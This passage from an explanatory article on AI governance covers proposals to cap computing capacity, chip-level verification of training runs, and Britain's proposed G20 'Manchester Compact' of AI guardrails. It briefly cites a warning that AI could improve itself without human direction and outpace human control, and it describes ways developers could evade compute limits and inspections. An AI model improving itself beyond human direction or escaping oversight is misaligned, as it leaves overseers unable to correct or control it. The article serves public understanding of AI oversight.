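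Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That looks less likely now than when they wrote, because the companies closest to recursive self-improvement also serve millions of customers, often with the same chips and much the same models.

A cruder option is to limit new computing capacity. A post on the blog Continuations proposes that the United States and China do this, on the grounds that recursive self-improvement depends on adding huge amounts of capacity. Satellites can see a large data centre under construction, and its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to disguise. If capacity stopped growing and algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow at a little under half its current exponential rate. Developers could get around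 such a deal by moving existing chips from serving customers to training, but only until they ran out of chips to move.

A more precise limit requires access to the chips themselves. In "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing. The developer would later give inspectors a record of its training runs, so that the inspectors could check whether the snapshots came from a declared run. Governments would also track chip sales, to stop anyone building up a secret stock.

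Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a secret training run used 1% of a country's declared chips, a random sample of *n* declared chips would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. A sample of 300 would catch the run about 95% of the time. But inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about, so smuggling undermines verification as well as export controls. Each side would also have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the chips or used the inspections to steal its methods, and no two rival governments have tried such a system on each other.

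### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to get more countries to agree to less demanding rules. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. He cited a letter from the UK AI Security Institute, which had found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

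Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI must serve the public and be kept from bad actors.

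None of these limits how fast anyone may develop AI. That makes the Compact easier to sign, and its rules on reporting and outside checks could provide some of what a later limit would need. China joined a similarly broad statement at Bletchley Park in 2023, when it agreed to work with the United States, the European Union and others on managing AI risks, as The Japan Times' *China, U.S. and EU agree to work together on AI safety* (2023) reported. The competition between them still became fiercer after that agreement.

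The United States may be harder to persuade. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts the plan with Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. It also reports that the American counterpart of Britain's institute gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget. The timetable is also slow, as G20 leaders won't meet in Manchester until 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait that long, and the AI Security Institute plans to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami.
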